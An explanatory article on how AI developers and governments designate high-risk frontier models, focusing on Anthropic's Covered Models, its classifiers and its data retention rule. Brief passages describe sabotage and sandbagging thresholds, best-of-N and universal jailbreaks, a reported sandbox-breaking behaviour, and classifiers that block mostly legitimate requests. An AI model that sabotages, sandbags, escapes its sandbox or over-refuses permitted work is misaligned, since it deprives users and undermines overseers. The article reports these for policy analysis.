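# Safety designations for frontier AI models: how developers and governments define classes of model with elevated misuse risk

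## What a safety designation is and what it consists of

A safety designation is a decision by an AI developer or a government to place a named AI model in a class that carries extra duties or restrictions. For example, Anthropic placed its Claude Fable 5 model in a class called Covered Models, for which it keeps customers' data for at least 30 days. In June 2026, companies whose contracts with Anthropic ruled out any storage of their prompts and outputs, a setting known as zero data retention, had to give up that setting to use the new model. Anthropic later offered eligible customers a temporary exception. On its *Covered Models* help page, Anthropic explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so its safety systems need to examine usage over a period of time.

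### Terms

Many designations start from a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or government must treat a model differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets one such threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Other designations, such as Anthropic's Covered Models, start from a substantial increase in ability over earlier generations of model.

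Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a model to cause harm, for example by having it plan an intrusion into a hospital's network. The capabilities involved are nearly always dual-use, meaning that they serve both harmless and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them. Anthropic (2023) therefore said in the first version of its policy that it wanted to make powerful models safe to use rather than prohibit them. It planned to do so by adding safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capability, such as a classifier that screens prompts for harmful content or a rule that only vetted users get access.

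Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already have. A model that repeats what a chemistry textbook contains gives almost none. The amount of uplift depends on which tools the model is compared with. In 2023, Anthropic measured risk against search engines and textbooks. It left out other companies' language models because otherwise each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

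A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, contains the capability tests Anthropic ran before release. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Unlike system cards, these assess the company's models together, along with their safeguards.

### The six parts of a designation

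A designation has a trigger, a standard of evidence, a decision-maker, a scope, a set of consequences and sometimes a way to remove it. The trigger is a fact about a model that causes it to be considered for the class, such as a test result or the amount of computing used to train it.

The standard of evidence determines whether a developer designates a model when test results are ambiguous, as they often are. A developer can designate a model once tests show that it has the ability, or whenever they fail to show that it lacks the ability. OpenAI moved towards the second, stricter approach in August 2026 with Astra, then unreleased. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company tightened security because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the top level in its framework, although it had not yet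 classified Astra there. Anthropic had also moved towards the stricter approach in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Such rules catch more of the dangerous models but also restrict some that lack the ability.

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether a model belongs in a restricted class. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who make this judgement work for the organisation that wants to release the model or sit on its board. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on each Risk Report and on the deployment plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if the argument relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little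 to the risk other developers already create. OpenAI (2023), the first version of the company's Preparedness Framework, set up a Safety Advisory Group to weigh the evidence but left decisions to the company's leadership, which could act without the group and which the board could overrule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a similar arrangement in which the advisory group may review determinations and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

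A designation's scope covers products as well as models. The Covered Models terms also apply to models sold through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so a customer cannot avoid them by buying from a reseller. Older Claude models stay on their existing terms. Scope also includes which version of a model counts. In 2023, OpenAI committed to testing versions that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse and stripped of safeguards, because the version on sale might not show what the underlying model could do.

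The consequences can fall on customers, as the retention rule does, or on the developer, as in OpenAI's 2023 framework. Under that framework, the company scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop a model further only if that score was high or lower. A model that scored high before safeguards could therefore be released if the safeguards lowered its score to medium or below.

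Of all the parts of a safety designation, developers have written least about how it is removed. Under a footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model could drop a level if defences against the threat improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available through a source other than rival models. Anthropic says on its Covered Models page that it will update the list as designations change, but not what would lead it to remove a model.

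### Three kinds of trigger

Measured ability is the trigger most directly related to the harm. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity and compare its results with the threshold. This misses abilities that nobody thought to test for and underestimates those that the testers didn't fully draw out. In 2023, Anthropic allowed for hidden ability by counting a capability as present if extra training or better tools could bring it out for less than 1% of the original training cost. A year later it dropped fixed lists of tests, saying they could miss emerging risks or set too low a standard. It also conceded that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how wide a margin to leave below a threshold.

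Evidence that does not come from a test is weaker still. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of model use to assess the risk of automated research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

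Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Several statutes rely on it. But it measures an input, and methods improve. Developers therefore also speak of effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency:

effective increase = increase in compute × increase in efficiency

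Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which three times the compute and three times the efficiency make a ninefold increase in effective compute. A threshold set in raw operations reflects only the increase in compute. If efficiency triples, a developer can use about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to achieve what used to take 10^26, and so stay under a threshold of 10^26. A compute figure also doesn't show whether a model is good at virology or at translation.

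OpenAI and Anthropic have used effective compute in a more limited way, to decide when to test their models. In 2023, OpenAI planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In 2024, Anthropic planned a full assessment after every fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model.

Comparing a new model with earlier ones doesn't require an agreed test for any particular harm. If the new model is broadly much better at programming, science and long unsupervised tasks, the developer can treat that jump as a warning and act before anyone has worked out precisely which misuse it makes easier. The result depends heavily on the baseline. A series of models that improves in small steps might never take a "substantial" one, even if the tenth model is far more capable than the first. A developer whose earlier models were weak could take a very large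 step and still end up behind a rival's undesignated product. Comparison is probably most useful for detecting sudden change and least useful for measuring how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

### Misuse and the model's own conduct

The frameworks that set misuse thresholds also set thresholds for what a model might do, or make possible, without any malicious user. Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern people who would use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The third concerns models with wide access and some capacity for subterfuge, which could sabotage the organisation they operate in. The fourth concerns models that automate research, especially AI research. Anthropic would consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that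 plausibly include automation. The company has revised this threshold twice since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists autonomous replication and sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance in tests) under research because they do not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

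A classifier that screens customers' prompts does little to stop a model from tampering with its own developer's research, which can happen before the model has any customers. Anthropic's Risk Reports therefore cover an unreleased model only if it could pose risks of sabotage or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report, regardless of its weapons-related abilities.

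The two kinds of risk sometimes overlap. OpenAI's original framework tracked autonomy partly because an autonomous model lets a person misuse it at scale. In cybersecurity, a model that needs no expert guidance can also be directed by an unskilled attacker.

### From safety levels to risk reports, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories. Anthropic classed a chess program as ASL-1 and its own Claude 2 as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks meant to reveal an early ability to replicate itself. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later and pledged to pause training whenever a model's abilities outpaced the safety measures for its level. It recognized from the start that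 the biosafety analogy was imperfect, because the higher ASLs applied to systems nobody had built, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which apply to existing pathogens.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its four levels, which it applied to four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It called its thresholds speculative. In April 2025 it cut the levels to two and removed persuasion from the framework. High now means that a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical means that it could create unprecedented ones.

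California's legislature tried to define a class of models in law. Its bill SB 1047 applied to "covered models". The July 2024 text, as quoted by Foley & Lardner (2024), defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The bill also covered modified versions on which a third party had spent at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

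Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models and asked for rules informed by empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. His objection is fair against using compute to measure danger, but weaker against the bill's duties. As Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, these mainly required a developer with $100 million to spend on a model to write, publish and follow a safety plan of its own choosing.

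Anthropic loosened its scheme in stages. From October 2024, "ASL" referred to a set of safeguards rather than a model. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced most of the structure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, contrasts the original promise to pause with this rewrite, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that a developer that stops by itself may let less careful ones take the lead. It still undertakes to delay in certain cases, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. For future levels of ability, it dropped fixed lists of controls as "overly rigid" and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

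### Four meanings of "covered model"

"Covered model" now has at least four unrelated meanings, and a model can fall under one but not the others. Anthropic's Covered Models are a contractual class that has been in force since 9 June 2026 and matters mainly to customers. The US government's "covered frontier model" is a designation under Executive Order 14409 and is based on a classified test of cyber capability. SB 1047 defined covered models by compute and cost, but that definition has no legal force because the bill was vetoed.

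The remaining usage, and the easiest to misread, is in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which "cover" models in the ordinary sense of discussing them. The policy formally calls these "in-scope models", and they include every publicly released model, however modest. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) discussed Claude Sonnet 4, which the company kept under its lighter ASL-2 protections.

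The August 2026 edition discussed an internal system called Model 2. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, which is a Covered Model. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and no model of that name is on the Covered Models list. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the term "covered systems" and requires those that reach High to have sufficient safeguards before release.

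## Anthropic's Covered Models: the definition and the models it covers

Anthropic created its Covered Models class in June 2026, two months after it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations, which could use it only for cybersecurity work. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic restricted access mainly because Mythos Preview was skilled at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack.

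Anthropic had seen signs of unusual ability while training Mythos Preview. It spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February, its first such review before an internal release. Later tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers with very little human guidance.

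### Evidence of a step-up over Claude Opus 4.6

The CyberGym benchmark tests whether a model can find a known weakness in a real open-source project from a general description of it. Each model had one try at each of 1,507 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83, so Mythos Preview failed about half as often.

The gap was much wider when the models had to exploit a flaw as well as find it. Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and asked it to turn them into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15.2% of the time, according to hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of the system card. The test used the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other defences that normally surround it. These results are therefore evidence of a large difference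 between the two models, but much weaker evidence of how often either could break into a protected browser.

Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the problems that Anthropic ran from Cybench, an older set of challenges taken from hacking competitions, in every one of ten attempts. Cybench had stopped being useful because a perfect score sets only a lower limit on ability, and Anthropic said it was moving towards tests on real software.

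The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also ran Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack, and the model completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. But it does show that the model could carry out a long attack from start to finish, which a test of single flaws cannot show.

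Another outside group gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five insights needed to solve it, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The researchers who set the problem called this a significant step-up in usefulness for real research, but warned that the task was unusually well suited to AI because it was clearly defined and gave quick feedback.

### The bend in Anthropic's capability trend

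Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index to see whether its models' overall progress had sped up. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. It uses item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model on the same scale, so it can score a model that has been run on only some of the tests. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

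The company fitted two straight lines to the scores of its successive best models, one for an earlier period and one for a later period, and compared their slopes:

slope ratio = rate of improvement after the breakpoint ÷ rate of improvement before it

A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and found that its models had improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

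That range is wide because the later line is based on a handful of models. Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, since most available benchmarks are too easy for it. Anthropic found that the size of the bend changed considerably when it altered the data or the method, and said that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. The trend probably bent upward, but how sharply is close to unknown.

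The cause is also open to dispute, and it matters because one threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. A ratio of 1.86 or more could be a sign that this had begun. Anthropic argued that it had not, because its staff traced the gains to advances that human researchers made without much help from AI. It also pointed out that the slope reflects the help earlier models gave, so it can't measure what Mythos Preview will contribute to later ones. Employees reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, because research also depends on computing power. When Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself, it found that the contributions were smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind.

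Outsiders mostly can't check the argument about human research, which would settle the matter if they could. Anthropic regards the details as too sensitive to publish, although it gave external reviewers more information. The company also said it was less confident that this model fell short of the threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

An exploit does the same damage whether people or earlier models made the progress that enabled it, so the cause of that progress hardly matters for misuse.

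### A restriction that the policy did not require

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview. A footnote in the system card says that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". None of the policy's four thresholds covers cyber capability, Anthropic's main concern. The company judged that the risk of catastrophe remained low in the areas the policy does cover, and that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

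This may be a sign that Anthropic will be more careful than its rules require, but it also means the company could have sold Mythos Preview to the public without breaking its policy. Anthropic kept that freedom two months later, when it turned this one-off decision into a standing class of models.

### Project Glasswing

Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a model of similar ability. The partners included Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase, Google, Apple and Microsoft, according to techyes.

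The safeguard in Glasswing was the choice of partners. Anthropic monitored the partners' use of the model but did not block any of it. Its classifiers sorted suspicious exchanges into three groups: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits, and ordinary dual uses such as looking for vulnerabilities. Blocking the second and third groups would have stopped the work the partners had joined to do.

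That approach wouldn't work for a public release. Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk ones in any model this strong that it sold to the general public. It first wanted to test the new safeguards on weaker models, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Opus 4.7 AI Model* (2026). Opus 4.7, released later in April, was the first of these models.

### One model sold as two products

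On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5, which was open to everyone and had the new safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which was limited to approved partners and had some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic called both "Mythos-class", its name for models at or above the level of Mythos Preview.

Fable 5 came with a new set of classifiers. When one of them detects a risky request, Fable does not answer. The request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice that this has happened. At launch the classifiers covered three subjects:

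- **Cybersecurity.** The classifiers covered writing exploits and also the wider work of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving through a network.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons. It now sent most requests in both fields to Opus 4.8, partly because it feared that well-funded groups would use the model for dangerous research.
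- **Distillation.** This is the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A rival could use it to copy much of Fable's ability and release the copy without safeguards.

Another safeguard concerned people developing their own advanced language models. After launch, Anthropic changed it so that it, too, passes requests to an Opus model.

The fallback reduces the harm when a classifier makes a mistake, since the user still gets an answer, but a person with bad intentions gets one too. CyberScoop noted that Opus 4.8 would still give Fable's users "impressive – though not unique" help with dual-use security work. Anthropic had judged Opus 4.8 much less capable than Mythos Preview in this field. The routing therefore withholds the new model's added ability but leaves users with a model that was already on sale.

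The classifiers performed well overall in testing. When testers did not try to get around the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's offensive cyber tasks. A public bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short period of testing. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

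The name "Mythos 5" can refer to the model with different sets of permissions. Glasswing partners got it with the cyber safeguards lifted. A planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. By November, organisations could apply through two schemes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity scheme, but only inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws.

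### Why the classifiers stop mostly legitimate requests

Anthropic admitted at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than it would like. An executive told Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. This is partly Anthropic's choice, but much of it happens because misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier stops far more harmless users than harmful ones.

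In this invented example, 100 of 100,000 sessions with a model are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly stops 4% of the harmless ones.

- Malicious sessions stopped: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless sessions stopped: 99,900 × 0.04 = 3,996
- Share of stopped sessions that were malicious: 95 ÷ (95 + 3,996) ≈ 2.3%

About 98 of every 100 sessions the classifier stops are harmless. If Anthropic cut the error rate on harmless sessions to 1%, the malicious share of stopped sessions would rise only to about 9%. Without that improvement, one in 25 of all sessions would have to be malicious for half of the stops to be justified.

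A developer can reduce wrongful stops by making the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier then misses more attacks. One missed attack could do great damage, whereas a wrongful stop leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer, so it makes sense to accept many wrongful stops. Zvi Mowshowitz defended this tradeoff on similar grounds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that customers who disliked the classifiers could keep using Opus 4.8 on the same terms as before, and that Anthropic was never going to offer them an unrestricted Mythos instead. That is a fair answer for a programmer who occasionally triggers the classifiers, but it is less useful to a biologist, who at launch would have had most of their work sent to the older model anyway.

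Anthropic reported in its launch post that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it did not say how many of those sessions were harmless. The figure is therefore not an error rate, though it implies that no more than roughly 5% of harmless sessions triggered a classifier.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. According to the model's system card, its cyber safeguards matched Fable 5's, except that users could search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic expected the classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. If allowing these searches explains most of the expected drop, then most of Fable 5's cyber interventions had involved such searches, which are everyday work for defenders. Fable 5.1 allowed them from the end of August.

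The next version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Help Net Security reported that blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. If so, at least half of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked probably did not need blocking. This inference is rough because "robust" may refer only to how well the classifiers resist attempts to bypass them.

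### The definition, clause by clause

Anthropic defines a Covered Model as a Claude model whose capabilities "represent a substantial step up from prior generations and create elevated risk if misused". The first version of Anthropic's page, on 9 June, had the same wording as the page on 24 November.

Anthropic does not say how large a **"substantial step up from prior generations"** must be, or which generations it means. The missing baseline is the more serious gap. Anthropic told customers that Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview, or somewhat stronger, in most cases. The first two Covered Models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were therefore hardly a step up from Mythos Preview, though they were a large step up from the Opus models that the public could already buy. They fit the definition only if the baseline is the Opus line, or Anthropic's models before April 2026.

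Anthropic names four fields: software engineering, agentic workflows (long tasks that a model carries out with tools and little supervision), scientific reasoning and cybersecurity. It introduces them with "for example", so a model could qualify through some other ability. It is unclear from the list whether one field is enough. Most business customers pay for the first two, and an advance in either would not by itself make a model dangerous.

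The clause **"elevated risk if misused"** has to separate dangerous progress from ordinary progress. It covers only risk from misuse, not risk from the model's own conduct. It also appears to refer to risk before safeguards, because Anthropic designated both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. If Anthropic had counted the risk that remained after classifiers were applied, it would have had a reason to treat the two differently.

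According to the start of the page, Anthropic "may designate" models when they "cross capability thresholds", so it can leave a model off the list even if the model fits the definition. The page doesn't specify the thresholds, and further down it mentions only capabilities that warrant additional safeguards.

The definition contains no number and names no test. Anthropic does not say who in the company decides which models are covered, gives no outside body a role in that decision, and has published no rule for taking a model off the list.

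Defining Covered Models by a benchmark score would have drawbacks. Mythos Preview had already scored 100% on one cyber benchmark, so a threshold tied to that test would be useless for later models. A published threshold would also give Anthropic an incentive to keep its models just below it. These drawbacks don't explain why Anthropic doesn't say who makes the decision or publish its reasons after each one. A customer whose contracts forbid storing any data has to wait for each release to learn whether it can use the new model.

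Anthropic's promises about future models also differ. In its June launch post, Anthropic said that the 30-day retention rule would apply to "future models with similar or higher capability levels". Its help page, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, limits the rule to future models with similar capabilities "that we designate as covered models". The launch post's wording doesn't require this designation, so it covers any sufficiently capable model.

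### The list on 24 November 2026

Anthropic had designated six models by 24 November 2026, in three pairs:

| Designation date | General release | Approved partners only |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic designated each Covered Model at launch and has not removed any from the list. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed on the list after newer versions replaced them, and after a US export control led Anthropic to suspend both for part of June.

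Mythos Preview was the first Mythos-class model, but it has never been on the list of Covered Models. This is probably because the Covered Models class did not exist until 9 June, when Mythos Preview's users could move to Mythos 5, and because those users were already working under special terms.

The later pairs fit the phrase "substantial step up" less clearly. Fable 5.1 improved on the June model in coding and multi-step office work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic said that the 5.1 models met or exceeded Mythos 5's performance in cybersecurity, which is a modest claim. The case for Mythos 5.2 is somewhat better, because an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for vulnerabilities. Even so, Anthropic probably designated these models because they were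 as capable as an existing Covered Model, not because each was much more capable than the last. That criterion is sensible, but it differs from the published one.

### Claude Opus 5: a step-up without the risk

Opus 5, released in July 2026, was the first test of whether Anthropic would designate a very capable model from outside the Fable and Mythos series. It was better than the previous Opus model at software engineering and agentic work. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, a coding benchmark. Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on another coding test, CursorBench, and beat Fable 5 at operating a computer. The Decoder reported that it also scored 1,720 to Fable 5's 1,574 on a test of office tasks that uses chess-style ratings.

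Anthropic did not designate Opus 5 a Covered Model because of the second half of the definition. The company said that Opus 5 did not advance the frontier in risky dual-use abilities and remained behind Mythos 5 in biology research and offensive cybersecurity. On OSS-Fuzz, an internal test in which a model looks for vulnerabilities and then tries to exploit them, Opus 5 found about as many vulnerabilities as Mythos 5 but was far worse at exploiting them. A model that can find flaws but can't exploit them is more useful to defenders than to attackers.

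So an advance in two of the four example fields is not enough, and a model also seems to need something like Mythos-level ability in cyberattacks or biology. On this reading, the definition is coherent and Anthropic was right to leave out Opus 5.

The gap was partly deliberate, because Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz also attributes the model's weakness in the most worrying areas partly to training that Anthropic left out. But the model's cyber ability still improved substantially as a side effect of general progress. A gap that depends on leaving out some training may not last, and this one lasted about two months.

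### Claude Opus 5.5: matching scores and no designation

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts it level with Fable 5.1, a Covered Model, on most work. Opus 5 had also been roughly level with Fable 5 on most work, but it was behind in the dangerous subjects, where Opus 5.5 had now caught up.

Opus 5.5 met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In chemistry and biology it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic placed both models at the same level of its weapons thresholds. The company gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biology safeguards that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had. The model's cyber classifiers enforced the same rules as Opus 5's, with a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks. Most cybersecurity tasks that users send to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8 instead,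 according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that Anthropic explained this caution by describing the model's biology and cyber abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5.1.

Opus 5.5 therefore seems to meet both halves of the definition at least as well as Fable 5.1 does, but it was not on the list on 24 November. An oversight is unlikely, because Anthropic had updated the list on 9 November to add Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The company has not put Opus 5.5 under the same retention rule by another route either. According to its Covered Models page, every model not on the list stays on the customer's existing agreement and settings. The page gives no reason for leaving a model off.

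Fable 5.1 was only modestly ahead of Fable 5 when Anthropic designated it. If Opus 5.5 was left off because it was not a step up from the models Anthropic already had by September, which were equally capable, then Fable 5.1 should have been left off too.

Anthropic may also have information that the published tests don't capture. It saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, and benchmarks can make two models look more alike than they are in practice. In November, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 without its safeguards rediscovered 81.3%. But that gap is weak evidence of a difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, the earlier model that Opus 5.5 matched in September and that was already on the list.

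Better safeguards do not seem to explain why Anthropic did not require retention for Opus 5.5. That model launched with strong classifiers and with preserved thinking, a measure against distillation that stops customers from editing the model's earlier context. But Anthropic designated Fable 5.1, which also had preserved thinking, and Fable 5.2, which launched seven weeks after Opus 5.5 with safeguards that Anthropic called as robust as those of its predecessor.

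The commercial explanation is harder to dismiss. Some customers can't let Anthropic store their data, and if it designated every strong model, they could use only its old ones. Opus 5.5 gives them nearly the ability of Fable without the retention rule. Anthropic knows the rule is a problem for these customers, since it has offered some of them a temporary exception for the Fable models. But there is no direct evidence that this is why it left Opus 5.5 off the list.

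Covered Model designations seem to follow the product line, which is the explanation that fits every decision so far. All six Covered Models are called Fable or Mythos, and no Opus model has ever been one. When Anthropic announced that Opus 5 would have no retention requirement, it described this as "consistent with prior Opus models", which refers to the product line and not to risk. Anthropic may have had a commercial motive for designating models this way. The wording "may designate" allows it, but it seems inconsistent with the June promise to cover future models of similar or higher capability.

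Opus 5.5 also suggests that the 30-day retention rule is what distinguishes Covered Models. Opus 5.5 is not a Covered Model and lacks that rule, but it has the classifiers, the fallback to Opus 4.8 and the verification schemes. Anthropic justified the rule by saying that some misuse can be seen only across many requests, which should be as true of Opus 5.5 as of Fable 5.1. For customers with zero data retention, Anthropic has therefore given up that form of detection on a model whose cyber scores equal or exceed those of Mythos 5.1.

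## Data retention as a contract condition for Covered Models

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on every platform on 9 June 2026, the day the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic promised to use the stored prompts and outputs only for safety, and not to train new Claude models on them.

After the 30-day minimum, Anthropic deletes the data automatically unless it is investigating a safety matter or the law requires it to keep the data. Zero data retention (ZDR) is unavailable in any workspace, company account or cloud subscription with access to a Covered Model. A customer can keep ZDR in one workspace and give it up in another to use a Covered Model there.

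### Who the rule affected

The rule changed nothing for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, or for companies using the ordinary chat product on an Enterprise plan, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Anthropic says the change applied only to organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), whether on Anthropic's developer platform, in its coding tool Claude Code, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

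That group was larger than it sounds because many companies use Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product that runs models from many developers. Customers' data had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model on Bedrock, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS still stores nothing that customers send to Claude Opus 4.8, whichever setting they choose. A Bedrock customer could therefore lose zero retention without ever having negotiated for it.

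### Which harms need stored data

Anthropic gives three examples of misuse that shows up only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. The others are espionage by states and campaigns to steal data and extort its owners.

Many harms can be detected without stored data. A classifier that checks each request as it arrives can recognize an outright request for a working exploit. Fable 5's classifiers did well in testing against such requests.

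Repeated attempts are harder to stop. Suppose that a classifier blocks 99% of the variations of a forbidden prompt, and that each variation has an independent chance of getting through. An attacker who sends 300 of them succeeds at least once with this probability:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Real variations resemble one another, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a patient attacker can still get past an accurate classifier. This only weakly supports storing every prompt, because the attacker in the example would trigger the classifier about 297 times, which a simple count of blocked requests would reveal. Anthropic already has the data for such a count, since it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with ZDR.

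The case for storage is much stronger when every request looks ordinary. Over two weeks, an intruder might ask a model to explain a network diagram, tidy up a login script and sort stolen documents. No single request would trigger a classifier, so the developer could not detect the misuse by counting blocked requests. Stored text also lets a developer that discovers a new jailbreak search for earlier uses of it. Storing only a risk score for each request would protect privacy better, but the developer could then search past requests only for patterns the score was designed to measure.

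Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that attackers have misused its enterprise customers' accounts, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A sudden change in volume or location might reveal some uses of stolen credentials without anyone storing a prompt, but a thief who imitated the normal pattern of use could be detected only from the content.

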